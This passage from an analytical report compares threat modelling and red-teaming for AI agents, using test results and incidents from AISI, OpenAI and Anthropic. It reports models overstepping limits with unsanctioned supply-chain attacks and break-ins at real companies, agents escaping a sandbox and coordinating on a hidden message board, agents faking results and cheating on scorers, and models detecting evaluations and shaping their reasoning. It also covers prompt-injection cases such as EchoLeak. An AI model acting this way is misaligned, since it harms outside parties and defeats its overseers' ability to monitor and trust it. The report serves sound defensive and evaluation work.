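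The frameworks differed less in how often injections succeeded, and which had the higher rate depended on the attacker. Attacks succeeded slightly more often in OpenClaw with a separate critic (56.8% against 55.5%), but more often in the Agents SDK when the target was its own critic (66.1% against 61.4%). These gaps are too small to show that either framework is safer.

Results also depend on the model's standing instructions. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, and counted bad outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised payments. It ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.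 Sol's overall rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it.

The clinic therefore can't rely on its supplier's figures for the model alone. It has to test the assistant as installed, with its own instructions and tools, and a change to the surrounding program is a reason to test again even if the model stays the same.

### An attack that nobody requested

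On 28 September 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The models were given a difficult security challenge and were not asked to attack anyone's software outside it. In the simulation, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the attacks could not reach any real system.

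According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity. OpenAI's system card gives other counts from AISI's pre-release testing, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

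These rates show what a small test would have missed:

| Model and test | Share of runs with an attack | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September result | 29.2% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release, internet not mentioned | 12.0% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September result | 6.3% | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release, internet ruled out | 0.4% | 748 |

A team that gave each model ten runs would probably have caught Astra, but had about an even chance of clearing Sol. The last column is also calculated as if the rates were exact. If the 6.3% came from 3 attacks in 48 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and the number of runs needed would be between 16 and about 230.

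Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Astra's 12.0% and 29.2%, because with 499 runs the 95% interval around the lower figure is only about 9% to 15%. The two sets of runs probably differed in their scenarios, the version of the model or what counted as an attack. The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret. With a clearer statement of scope, the attacks still occurred but were about 30 times rarer, which made their trigger much harder to find.

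Astra often considered in its reasoning what was in scope, and went ahead anyway. It also often asked for permission. AISI's setup automatically told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Anyone who runs such an agent unattended, with automatic replies to keep it going, creates the same conditions.

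OpenAI ran a similar test, which ranked the two models in the opposite order. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and placed a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment, where a well-behaved agent should leave it alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both tests give an agent a task it can barely do and measure whether it attacks something else, yet a buyer who had seen only one of them would have wrongly predicted which model did worse on the other.

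AISI based its simulation on things agents had already done. In one real case, AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. Its researchers say that past incidents are a valuable guide to what to test, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still an open problem.

### When the scoring goes wrong

When testers run a system thousands of times, a program usually has to score the runs. The program can check the result directly, as with the clinic's mailbox. The benchmark that Kang and colleagues used works this way. Checking the result is more reliable than judging the agent's account of what it did, but it doesn't show how the result came about.

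CAISI found this problem in Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. CAISI read the records of the runs and found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer on the internet in three cases, and o3, another OpenAI model, had done so in one. It found no such cases among nine other models. The strings were correct, so a program that compares strings would have counted all four as solved.

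Four cases barely change a benchmark score, but other tests have found more cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI caught all five models it examined taking shortcuts or forbidden actions in security tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

Evaluators can respond by reading more of the records. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript, and has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable automated graders are. Using another language model to read the records adds a second judge that makes errors of its own. In a test of whether agents ask for consent, OpenAI manually reviewed cases in which such a monitor seemed to have missed a violation.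 Most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, some of them over which file operation needed the user's approval.

Repeated attempts make false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose the clinic's judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless runs. A letter that never works has a 1% chance of looking successful after one attempt, but a 22% chance after 25 attempts and a 63% chance after 100. Missed leaks do less harm. If the judge overlooks one leak in ten, a letter that works 2% of the time will appear to work 1.8% of the time, and the chance of catching it at least once in 100 attempts falls only from 87% to 84%. It is therefore worth having a person check every reported success, which is usually practical because there are few of them.

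### When the model recognises the test

A correct score can still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Tests may not be difficult to detect. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent running on OpenClaw inside a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name, who one of its human operators was, and part of its research history, despite precautions.

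Testers mostly look in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, for signs that it recognises a test. In the deception tests described in OpenAI's card, Apollo found remarks about being evaluated in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting used and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the second-highest. Because Astra made such remarks so often and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. The same caution applies to the 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, which show that Astra can do this, but the rate outside a test may not be 0.17%.

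In response, OpenAI made the test more like ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had each model continue from there with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of this awareness, Astra received 57% fewer flags than Sol, so the visible awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result.

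OpenAI also showed a language model pairs of continuations, one original and one simulated, and asked it to pick the original. The model chose Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. The simulation is therefore fairly convincing, at least to another model.

AISI's supply-chain test shows that a model's recognition of a test can also make the result overstate the danger. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think that nobody real would suffer, the 29.2% figure would be too high. AISI accepts that this would make its evidence notably weaker, but points out that in earlier incidents other developers' models declared parts of a real environment to be simulated and then took actions outside their assignment.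 Wrongly believing that an environment is simulated can therefore lead a model to take such actions.

All of these replies depend on the model writing down what it has noticed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has much more control over what goes into it. When told to keep certain words out of its reasoning or to write it in a particular style, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Searching Astra's reasoning for remarks about being tested may therefore miss more of the times it recognizes a test than the same search would with earlier models.

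## Studies that set both methods against the same threats

The students who analysed a newspaper system and the testers who attacked Claude worked on different systems, so their results can't show which method finds more threats. For a fair comparison, researchers must apply both methods to the same system, or at least check both against the same list of threats. In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) presented a wargame in which a blue team defended a swarm of surveillance drones and a red team planned attacks on it.

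### A wargame over a drone swarm

The drones patrol the edge of a military base. One operator supervises the swarm by telling an AI agent what he wants. The agent sends commands to the drones through a tool server, and a computer vision model searches the sensor data for intruders. If the model detects one, the system should alert the operator.

The blue team had a diagram of the system and used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences. STPA-Sec works backwards from losses to the unsafe commands that could cause them. The team preferred defences that would help in several scenarios.

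The red team used a modified version of STPA-Sec. It had incomplete knowledge of the system, so it worked out five responsibilities that any such system would have: choosing a mission plan, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping each drone stable on its route, and recognising things worth reporting. All five existed in the blue team's design. The red team then looked for attacks that would work however the blue team had implemented these responsibilities, and listed the reconnaissance it would need before attacking.

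The teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. The blue team put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team put loss of sensitive information first. The hazards they identified also mostly matched, though the blue team missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues consider this agreement natural, because hazards don't depend on how engineers build the system.

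Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in detail. All three are meant to keep the drone from raising an alert when an unidentified person is present.

In one attack, the intruders disguise themselves as friendly soldiers. The red team reasoned that a system guarding a base can't raise an alarm whenever it sees one of the base's own soldiers. But the blue team had planned to identify its soldiers with AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read, so the attack fails. This result depends on intruders being unable to obtain a tag, but an intruder with a good photograph of one could presumably copy it.

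Another attack uses decoys. The drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create ambiguous signals to draw it away from the real intruders. The blue team has no defence, so the attack succeeds. Analysts can find this attack on paper, because the designers intended the drone to behave this way.

The remaining attack uses an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a vision model fail. Intruders wear patches so that the model doesn't recognise them as people. The blue team had considered adversarial training, in which developers include such patterns in the model's training, and image processing to weaken the pattern. Neither team could tell whether these defences would be enough, and the recorded outcome is that practical red-teaming is required.

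In a threat tree, the patch would be a leaf that both teams had found but whose success rate neither could estimate. The rate depends on how the model reacts to a particular patch at a given distance and in a given light. Testers could measure it, with the same limits as for the clinic's letters. If an intruder wearing one patch approached 30 times and the drone raised the alarm every time, the rule of three would put that patch's success rate below about 10% in those conditions. The blue team would learn little from this about a patch that somebody designed after studying the defences. Such a patch is a concern because researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress in making image classifiers robust to them (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*).

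The red team devised 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the blue team's system, even though the red team had incomplete knowledge of it. The blue team had anticipated 10 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

Many of the attacks had little to do with AI. The red team proposed stringing up wires less than a millimetre thick for drones to hit, using mirrors to confuse their laser sensors, draining their batteries, and overwhelming the operator with alerts from several drones at once. Only about a quarter of the attacks that Walsh and colleagues name directly target a vision or language model, for example by filling the language model's memory with false alarms. Walsh and colleagues credit STPA-Sec with getting the red team to consider the whole system. The list of attacks fits this explanation, but no red team worked without STPA-Sec for comparison.

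The tallies are harder to interpret. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks and develop defences, but their blue team anticipated fewer than half of the 21 attacks. Even if those attacks were a random sample of everything an enemy might try, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 70%. The published tallies also don't show whether the blue team had anticipated the ten attacks that at least partly succeeded. All ten may have been among the 11 it missed, in which case better analysis would have helped. Or it may have foreseen most of them and needed better defences to stop them.

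Walsh and colleagues report no attack on a running system, so the outcomes appear to be judgements about the design. Both teams also used structured analysis. The wargame therefore compares analysts thinking as defenders with analysts thinking as attackers, more than it compares a tree with a test. It covers only one scenario, but it suggests that a second group can add a lot to the first group's list, as also happened with the two automotive teams. It also offers a practical way to divide the work, since Walsh and colleagues found that the exercise helped to identify which defences need further research or testing. For example, the patch needed a test, while the decoy attack did not.

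### Scripted and improvised attacks on medical records software

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) did attack a running system, OpenMRS, which resembles the clinic's record-keeping software. It is an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Researchers and students on a graduate security course searched it for vulnerabilities with four techniques.

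In systematic testing, the testers ran test cases they had written in advance from a published standard's list of security requirements. In exploratory testing, they made up tests as they went along, guided by experience and by what they had just seen. The other two techniques used automated tools. Dynamic tools generate inputs and send them to the running system, while static tools scan the source code without running it.

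| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Found by no other technique | Found per hour | Risk categories covered (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing | 37 | 11 | 0.69 | 9 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 157 | 2.22 | 7 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 13 | 0.55 | 7 |
| Static tools | 823 | 822 | 1.17 | 7 |

The paper's text gives somewhat different totals, such as 229 for exploratory testing, but the order of the techniques is the same. The risk categories are from the OWASP Top Ten, a regularly updated list of the most critical risks to web applications. The study could not cover one of the ten.

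The systematic testers covered every category they could and found 37 vulnerabilities, while the exploratory testers found 185. No one else found 11 of the 37, so the systematic testers found at most 26 of the exploratory testers' 185. The exploratory testers worked about three times as fast and, according to Elder and colleagues, found more severe vulnerabilities, but they found nothing in two of the categories. A list of requirements seems to have ensured that testers looked in every category they could, but not that they found much in each. The students who applied STRIDE had a similar experience.

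The static tools' lead depends partly on how vulnerabilities are counted. Of the 823 they found, 220 were the same omission repeated in different functions, where the programmers hadn't specified which types of web request could call the function. If Elder and colleagues had counted those as one vulnerability, the static total would have been 604. The result that every technique found something the others missed is more robust, because Austin and colleagues had earlier found the same on smaller medical records systems. Elder and colleagues designed their study as a follow-up to that work.

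Elder and colleagues also describe an experiment by Scandariato and colleagues in which nine participants used both static and dynamic tools. The participants found the dynamic tools more fun but worked more efficiently with the static ones. Using a static tool differs from analyzing an architecture, though, because the tool searches finished code for known patterns and doesn't account for an attacker's goals.

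Systematic testing is closer to testing from a threat tree, since a tester can write a case for each leaf just as for each requirement. But on the clinic's assistant, a tester who ran each scripted case only once would miss most of the occasional failures. An exploratory tester who noticed an odd reply could try fifty variations of the prompt. Improvising may therefore have a larger advantage for language models than it had for OpenMRS, unless the scripted tester repeats every case many times.

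### Which known threats to AI agents researchers have tested

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, compared the threats researchers have listed with those they have tested. The team, from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compiled 32 families of threats to AI agents from 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026. For each family, they recorded the part of the system affected, the trust boundary involved, the security property violated and the kinds of agent system on which researchers had tested those threats.

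They then examined 22 red-teaming studies that had each carried out at least one attack, and 11 security benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks came from those studies, so the two sets of evidence are not independent.

The tests mostly cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Fewer cover failures of human oversight, attacks that persist from one session to the next, or threats from the surrounding infrastructure and supply chain. Sixteen of the 22 studies and ten of the 11 benchmarks tested single agents, and only seven studies evaluated a defence.

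Each of these less-tested threats could occur at the clinic. If the assistant asks for approval forty times a day, a tired doctor may approve a message without reading it. If the assistant keeps notes, a sentence from Monday's letter could end up in them and cause a leak on Thursday, when the letter is no longer in the model's context. A translation tool could be harmless when the clinic installs it and become malicious after an update. Testers who start a fresh assistant for every letter and never involve a doctor can't find any of these threats, however many letters they send.

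The clustering is probably due partly to convenience. A program can plant an instruction, run the agent and check the result in minutes, but testing how tired doctors behave requires doctors to take part.

Baek and colleagues included only red-teaming studies that had publicly released material such as code, attack prompts or test data. They caution that the gaps therefore apply only to those 22 studies, and that other research may fill them. They add that a heavily tested threat doesn't necessarily have better evidence behind it.

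How the list was built also limits the comparison. Studies that invented or tested an attack could add threats to it, so some entries came from red-teaming. The review can show that researchers seldom tested a threat they had listed, but not how often testers found one that analysts had missed, because any such threat would have been added to the list. It therefore gives no recall figure for either method. A listed threat that nobody has tested may also turn out to be harmless.

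Even for well-tested threats, the results are hard to combine, because researchers mean different things by a successful attack. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task. In AiTM, the attacker intercepts messages between agents, and one version of the attack succeeds if the agents change their answers to multiple-choice questions as the attacker specified. MAMA measures how much an agent recovers when it tries to extract invented personal details that only another agent holds.

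These definitions can affect which design looks safer. Agents arranged in a chain, each passing its work to the next, were particularly vulnerable to AiTM's interception. In MAMA, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked least. Baek and colleagues point out that the two results don't conflict, because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different harms. They recommend reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's response, changed the agent's decision, or caused verifiable damage. The clinic's testers already do part of this if they keep separate records of messages that the filter blocked and messages that reached the mailbox.

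### Red teams that start with the model

Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these gaps. They draw on an earlier review that sorted 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional security red-teaming by the stages of an attack exercise each paper mentioned.

In the pre-engagement stage of a conventional exercise, the red team and its host agree on the scope, the attackers to imitate and the rules. Before attacking, the team also scans the system to see what it contains and analyses which weaknesses are worth exploiting. None of the 99 AI papers reported any of these stages or the exploitation of ordinary software. All of them reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 conventional papers did.

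The missing stages are the ones most like architecture analysis. A conventional red team draws at least a rough map of the system and decides what matters before it attacks, so it already combines the two methods to some extent. Published AI red-teaming mostly starts with the model. At the clinic, an AI red team would write letters, while a conventional one would try to steal a doctor's password. Neither would cover the whole tree. Comparisons between threat trees and typical AI red-teaming papers therefore cover only a narrow form of red-teaming.

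Sinha and colleagues give jailbreaks as an example of what can go wrong. Researchers work to make a model produce forbidden material, and critics reply that some of it can be found with a web search. A simple threat tree would have shown this, because "ask the model" and "search the web" would be two branches of the same OR node, and the attacker would take the easier one.

The counts describe papers, and actual practice may be better. A researcher who publishes a new attack technique has no host to agree on a scope with, and a company's red team may set a scope without writing about it. But Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), like Sinha and colleagues, argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current efforts concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the social and technical systems around them.

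Sinha and colleagues describe an objection to merging the two kinds of red-teaming: AI differs so much from other software that the structure of conventional security would hold the field back during a period of rapid change. They answer that attackers follow the easiest route, whether or not it passes through a model. This answer is persuasive when a team is looking for paths, but less so when it is looking for triggers. Scanning the clinic's network won't reveal which sentence makes the model comply, so a merged team would still need people who are good at finding such sentences.

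### What a decisive comparison would need

To settle which method finds more threats, researchers would need a running system whose threats they already know. They could build an assistant like the clinic's and plant flaws in it, such as a message tool that can send to any address or a notes feature that stores text from letters. Some of the flaws should be missing from published catalogues, or the exercise will mostly measure how well people use a checklist. Whoever plants the flaws should not belong to any of the competing teams.

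The researchers would then randomly assign teams to build a tree or attack the system, with equal time and equal access to documents. In the wargame, the teams differed in both what they knew and which side they took, so nobody can separate the two effects. Another group should do both within the same total hours, because an organisation with a week to spend will want to know whether a day spent building a tree makes four days of testing more productive.

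Researchers comparing the two methods would need many teams. In the newspaper study, recall varied widely between teams that had all learned the same method. If recall has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between teams and one method is better by 15 points on average, researchers would need about 28 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That would take a lot of work. To study a single system, Elder and colleagues needed four graduate students, who worked a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, and also used results from the course's assignments.

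The scoring also has to allow for the methods' different outputs, since analysts submit paths and testers submit attacks that worked. A judge who doesn't know which team produced an entry could reduce each attack to the path it used and merge duplicates under rules the researchers fixed beforehand. Otherwise, one omission that occurs in 220 places may be counted repeatedly and decide the winner.

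The researchers also have to check whether the analysts' paths are open. Failed letters don't prove that a path is closed, so they should temporarily replace the language model with a simple program that issues the harmful command every time. If the record reaches the mailbox, the path is open, however rarely the real model would take it. The judge can then score triggers separately with the real model.

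The comparison also depends on how many attempts the red team gets. If a trigger works 2% of the time, the team will probably miss it in ten attempts but find it in a hundred. Red-teaming could therefore find fewer threats than threat trees when it gets few attempts, and more when it gets many. A study should report results for several numbers of attempts, and whether the testers could revise their attacks after each failure.

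Researchers also need more than a count of threats to choose a method. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) proposes comparing detection techniques by the types of vulnerability they find, how exploitable these are and how much effort they take to fix. For an assistant, researchers should also compare how long the findings stay true. They could test this by replacing the model with its successor and running every successful attack again. Open paths should remain open if the permissions haven't changed, but many of the triggers may stop working. A comparison on a single model would give testers full credit for those triggers.

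## Incidents: which threats each method had missed

Real incidents are messier than an experiment with planted flaws, but nobody designed them to suit either method. The useful questions about each incident are whether an analyst could have seen the path that led to it in the architecture, whether testers could have produced the behaviour and how often, and what the developer had assumed. Developers and researchers have documented four incidents from 2025 and 2026 well enough to answer most of these questions. In three of the four, somebody on the defending side already knew about the path.

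### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's own emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email. Microsoft finished its fix in May and Aim Labs published the finding on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against customers.

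The path has four steps:

1. An outsider's email arrives in an employee's mailbox.
2. While working on a request from the employee, Copilot retrieves the email along with private company material.
3. The model follows an instruction in the email and puts some of the private material into an outgoing request.
4. The request reaches the outsider's server, although the employee has clicked on nothing.

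This attack follows the same path as the clinic's planted letter, except that the data leaves by a different route. An analyst could have drawn it from a description of the product, and somebody had found nearly the same path in Copilot a year earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email got Copilot to fetch sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". He blames the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and an analyst can see all three on a data flow diagram.

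Microsoft had also built defences on this path, so it had presumably already thought of the threat. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past a classifier meant to catch planted instructions and a safeguard that redacts links. Aim Labs added a trigger, an email that got through, and had to attack the running product to find it. Testers who worked through a fixed list of known injections might have seen the classifier stop every one and reported an attack success rate of zero.

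Copilot's design suggests a mistaken assumption, though Microsoft's official description of the flaw, as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, doesn't mention one. Copilot follows strict permissions that control what the employee may read, but not whose instructions the model may follow while it has that material in its context. Aim Labs' researchers objected that an outsider's email should never have been able to "relate to privileged data".

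EchoLeak has two official severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scores differ even though both sources recorded that the attacker needs no privileges and no help from the user. An analyst who borrows scores from the catalogue, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, would have to choose between the two scores.

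The same work describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers demonstrated it in 2025, and OpenAI fixed it that August. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer who monitored only its own computers could have missed it. The clinic's diagram would also omit this request if it covered only the clinic's own network.

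### A test environment as the system at risk

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the agents instead got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The internal model did most of the damage.

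OpenAI had assumed that the environment isolated the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they needed software packages, which they got from an internal package service that could fetch files from outside. An analyst tracing the flows would have seen that this service connected to both sides of the boundary. But the flaws that the agents used were previously unknown, so the analyst would have had to assume that an agent could take over the service to count it as a path. That would have required worst-case assumptions about every program that the model could reach, as well as about the model itself.

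OpenAI had designed its controls partly to prevent unauthorised outbound network activity, so this harm was already a root in its threat tree, at least implicitly. OpenAI now accepts that blocking direct access isn't enough when agents can get outside through shared services.

Another path required no flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but it had given many of them the same credentials for the package service, so they could leave text there for one another. A diagram has to include two agents, rather than a single circle marked "agent", to show this flow between them.

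OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had used this channel. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

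Sharing progress in this way makes repeated attempts much more likely to succeed. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and a single run has a 1% chance of completing each. An isolated run has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three, so a thousand isolated runs have about a 0.1% chance of producing a break-in. If every run can pass its progress to the others, each step has to work only once, and a thousand runs are almost certain to complete all three. At Hugging Face, one agent found exposed login credentials and posted them on the board, and another was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers.

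OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number, so the share that joined the attack is uncertain. It would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.9% if there were 80,000. Neither figure is a per-attempt success rate, because the runs influenced one another. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. A tester who ran one agent alone could not have observed this, because there would have been no board to join.

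The rate also depended on the task. OpenAI's own tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to take part. Testers who used solvable tasks and short runs would rarely have seen the behaviour. Customers testing the released product would rarely have seen it either. OpenAI later found that the instructions and program it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

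The agents broke in partly because of a mistake that no diagram could show. They had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer.

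Even so, OpenAI's own runs had revealed much of the problem before the breach:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
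- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had knocked the service out, staff found that somebody had gained an administrator's control over it.
- **6 July:** OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online, having blocked the flaws it had found and removed the shared credentials from new runs.
- **8 July:** Less than two days later, an agent reached the internet again, and agents went on to exploit a different flaw in the service.

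Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service had failed. That was weak evidence of safety, because three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The repair fixed the flaws the agents had already used but left the service between them and the internet. OpenAI removed the service from the environment only after the breach.

The evidence has gaps. The outside investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. They had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the reading. At least 7% of the transcripts contained results that the agents had faked, though Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the method.

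### "No internet access"

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The runs were exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text on another machine. The earliest incidents dated from April.

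The same configuration error was behind all three incidents. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. An architecture check could have found this, but not if it was done only on paper. An analyst working from the documents would have drawn the sealed network that both companies believed in, then built a complete threat tree from that incorrect diagram.

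Sending a request from the test machine to an outside address would reveal the error. This test needs no language model, and one successful request proves that the connection is open. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. In one exercise, the fictional target company also shared its name with a real website, which somebody could have discovered by looking up the name.

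The behaviour is a separate matter, and it differed between the three models:

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database of a real company | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
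| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

No one could have predicted these differences from a diagram, but six runs are too few to rank the models. If one of the six stops for reasons unrelated to the model, there is a 17% chance that it is the newest model's run. Anthropic says that the pattern is consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

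Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. But the rate could be far higher among runs where the model was stuck and had an open connection. Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each affected exercise, so nobody can calculate that rate from the published figures.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. The open connection explains how the attacks reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached one. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The configuration matters more for preventing a repeat, because closing the connection stops every model from reaching real companies, while better training only makes such attacks less frequent.

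### Ten runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks in late July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media reports that a member of the public had warned him, and that the agent then tried to discredit the warning from another fake account.

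An overall rate of 8% sounds low, but it doesn't describe any of the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Ten runs of each model would have had about a 90% chance of exposing the behaviour in Mythos 5 but only a 25% chance in Sol. The five models that never showed it averaged fewer than nine runs each, and even nine runs without it can't rule out a true rate of nearly 30%. The intervals in the table are also too narrow because they assume independent runs, but one agent left accounts, files and instructions online that later agents found and used.

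A low rate is also not very reassuring when a single run can do lasting damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff shut the tests down within about an hour.

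An architecture analysis would have listed the open connection immediately, but AISI already knew about it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI therefore misjudged how often a model would use a route that AISI already knew about. Its later simulation of supply-chain attacks measures how often models do this without exposing anyone to the attacks.

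In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct. Agents at OpenAI had faced impossible tasks too, and two of Anthropic's three incidents began when the model could not reach its intended target. Tests for this kind of behaviour should therefore include tasks that an agent can't complete legitimately, in an environment that testers have checked for ways out.

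### Drawing the path afterwards

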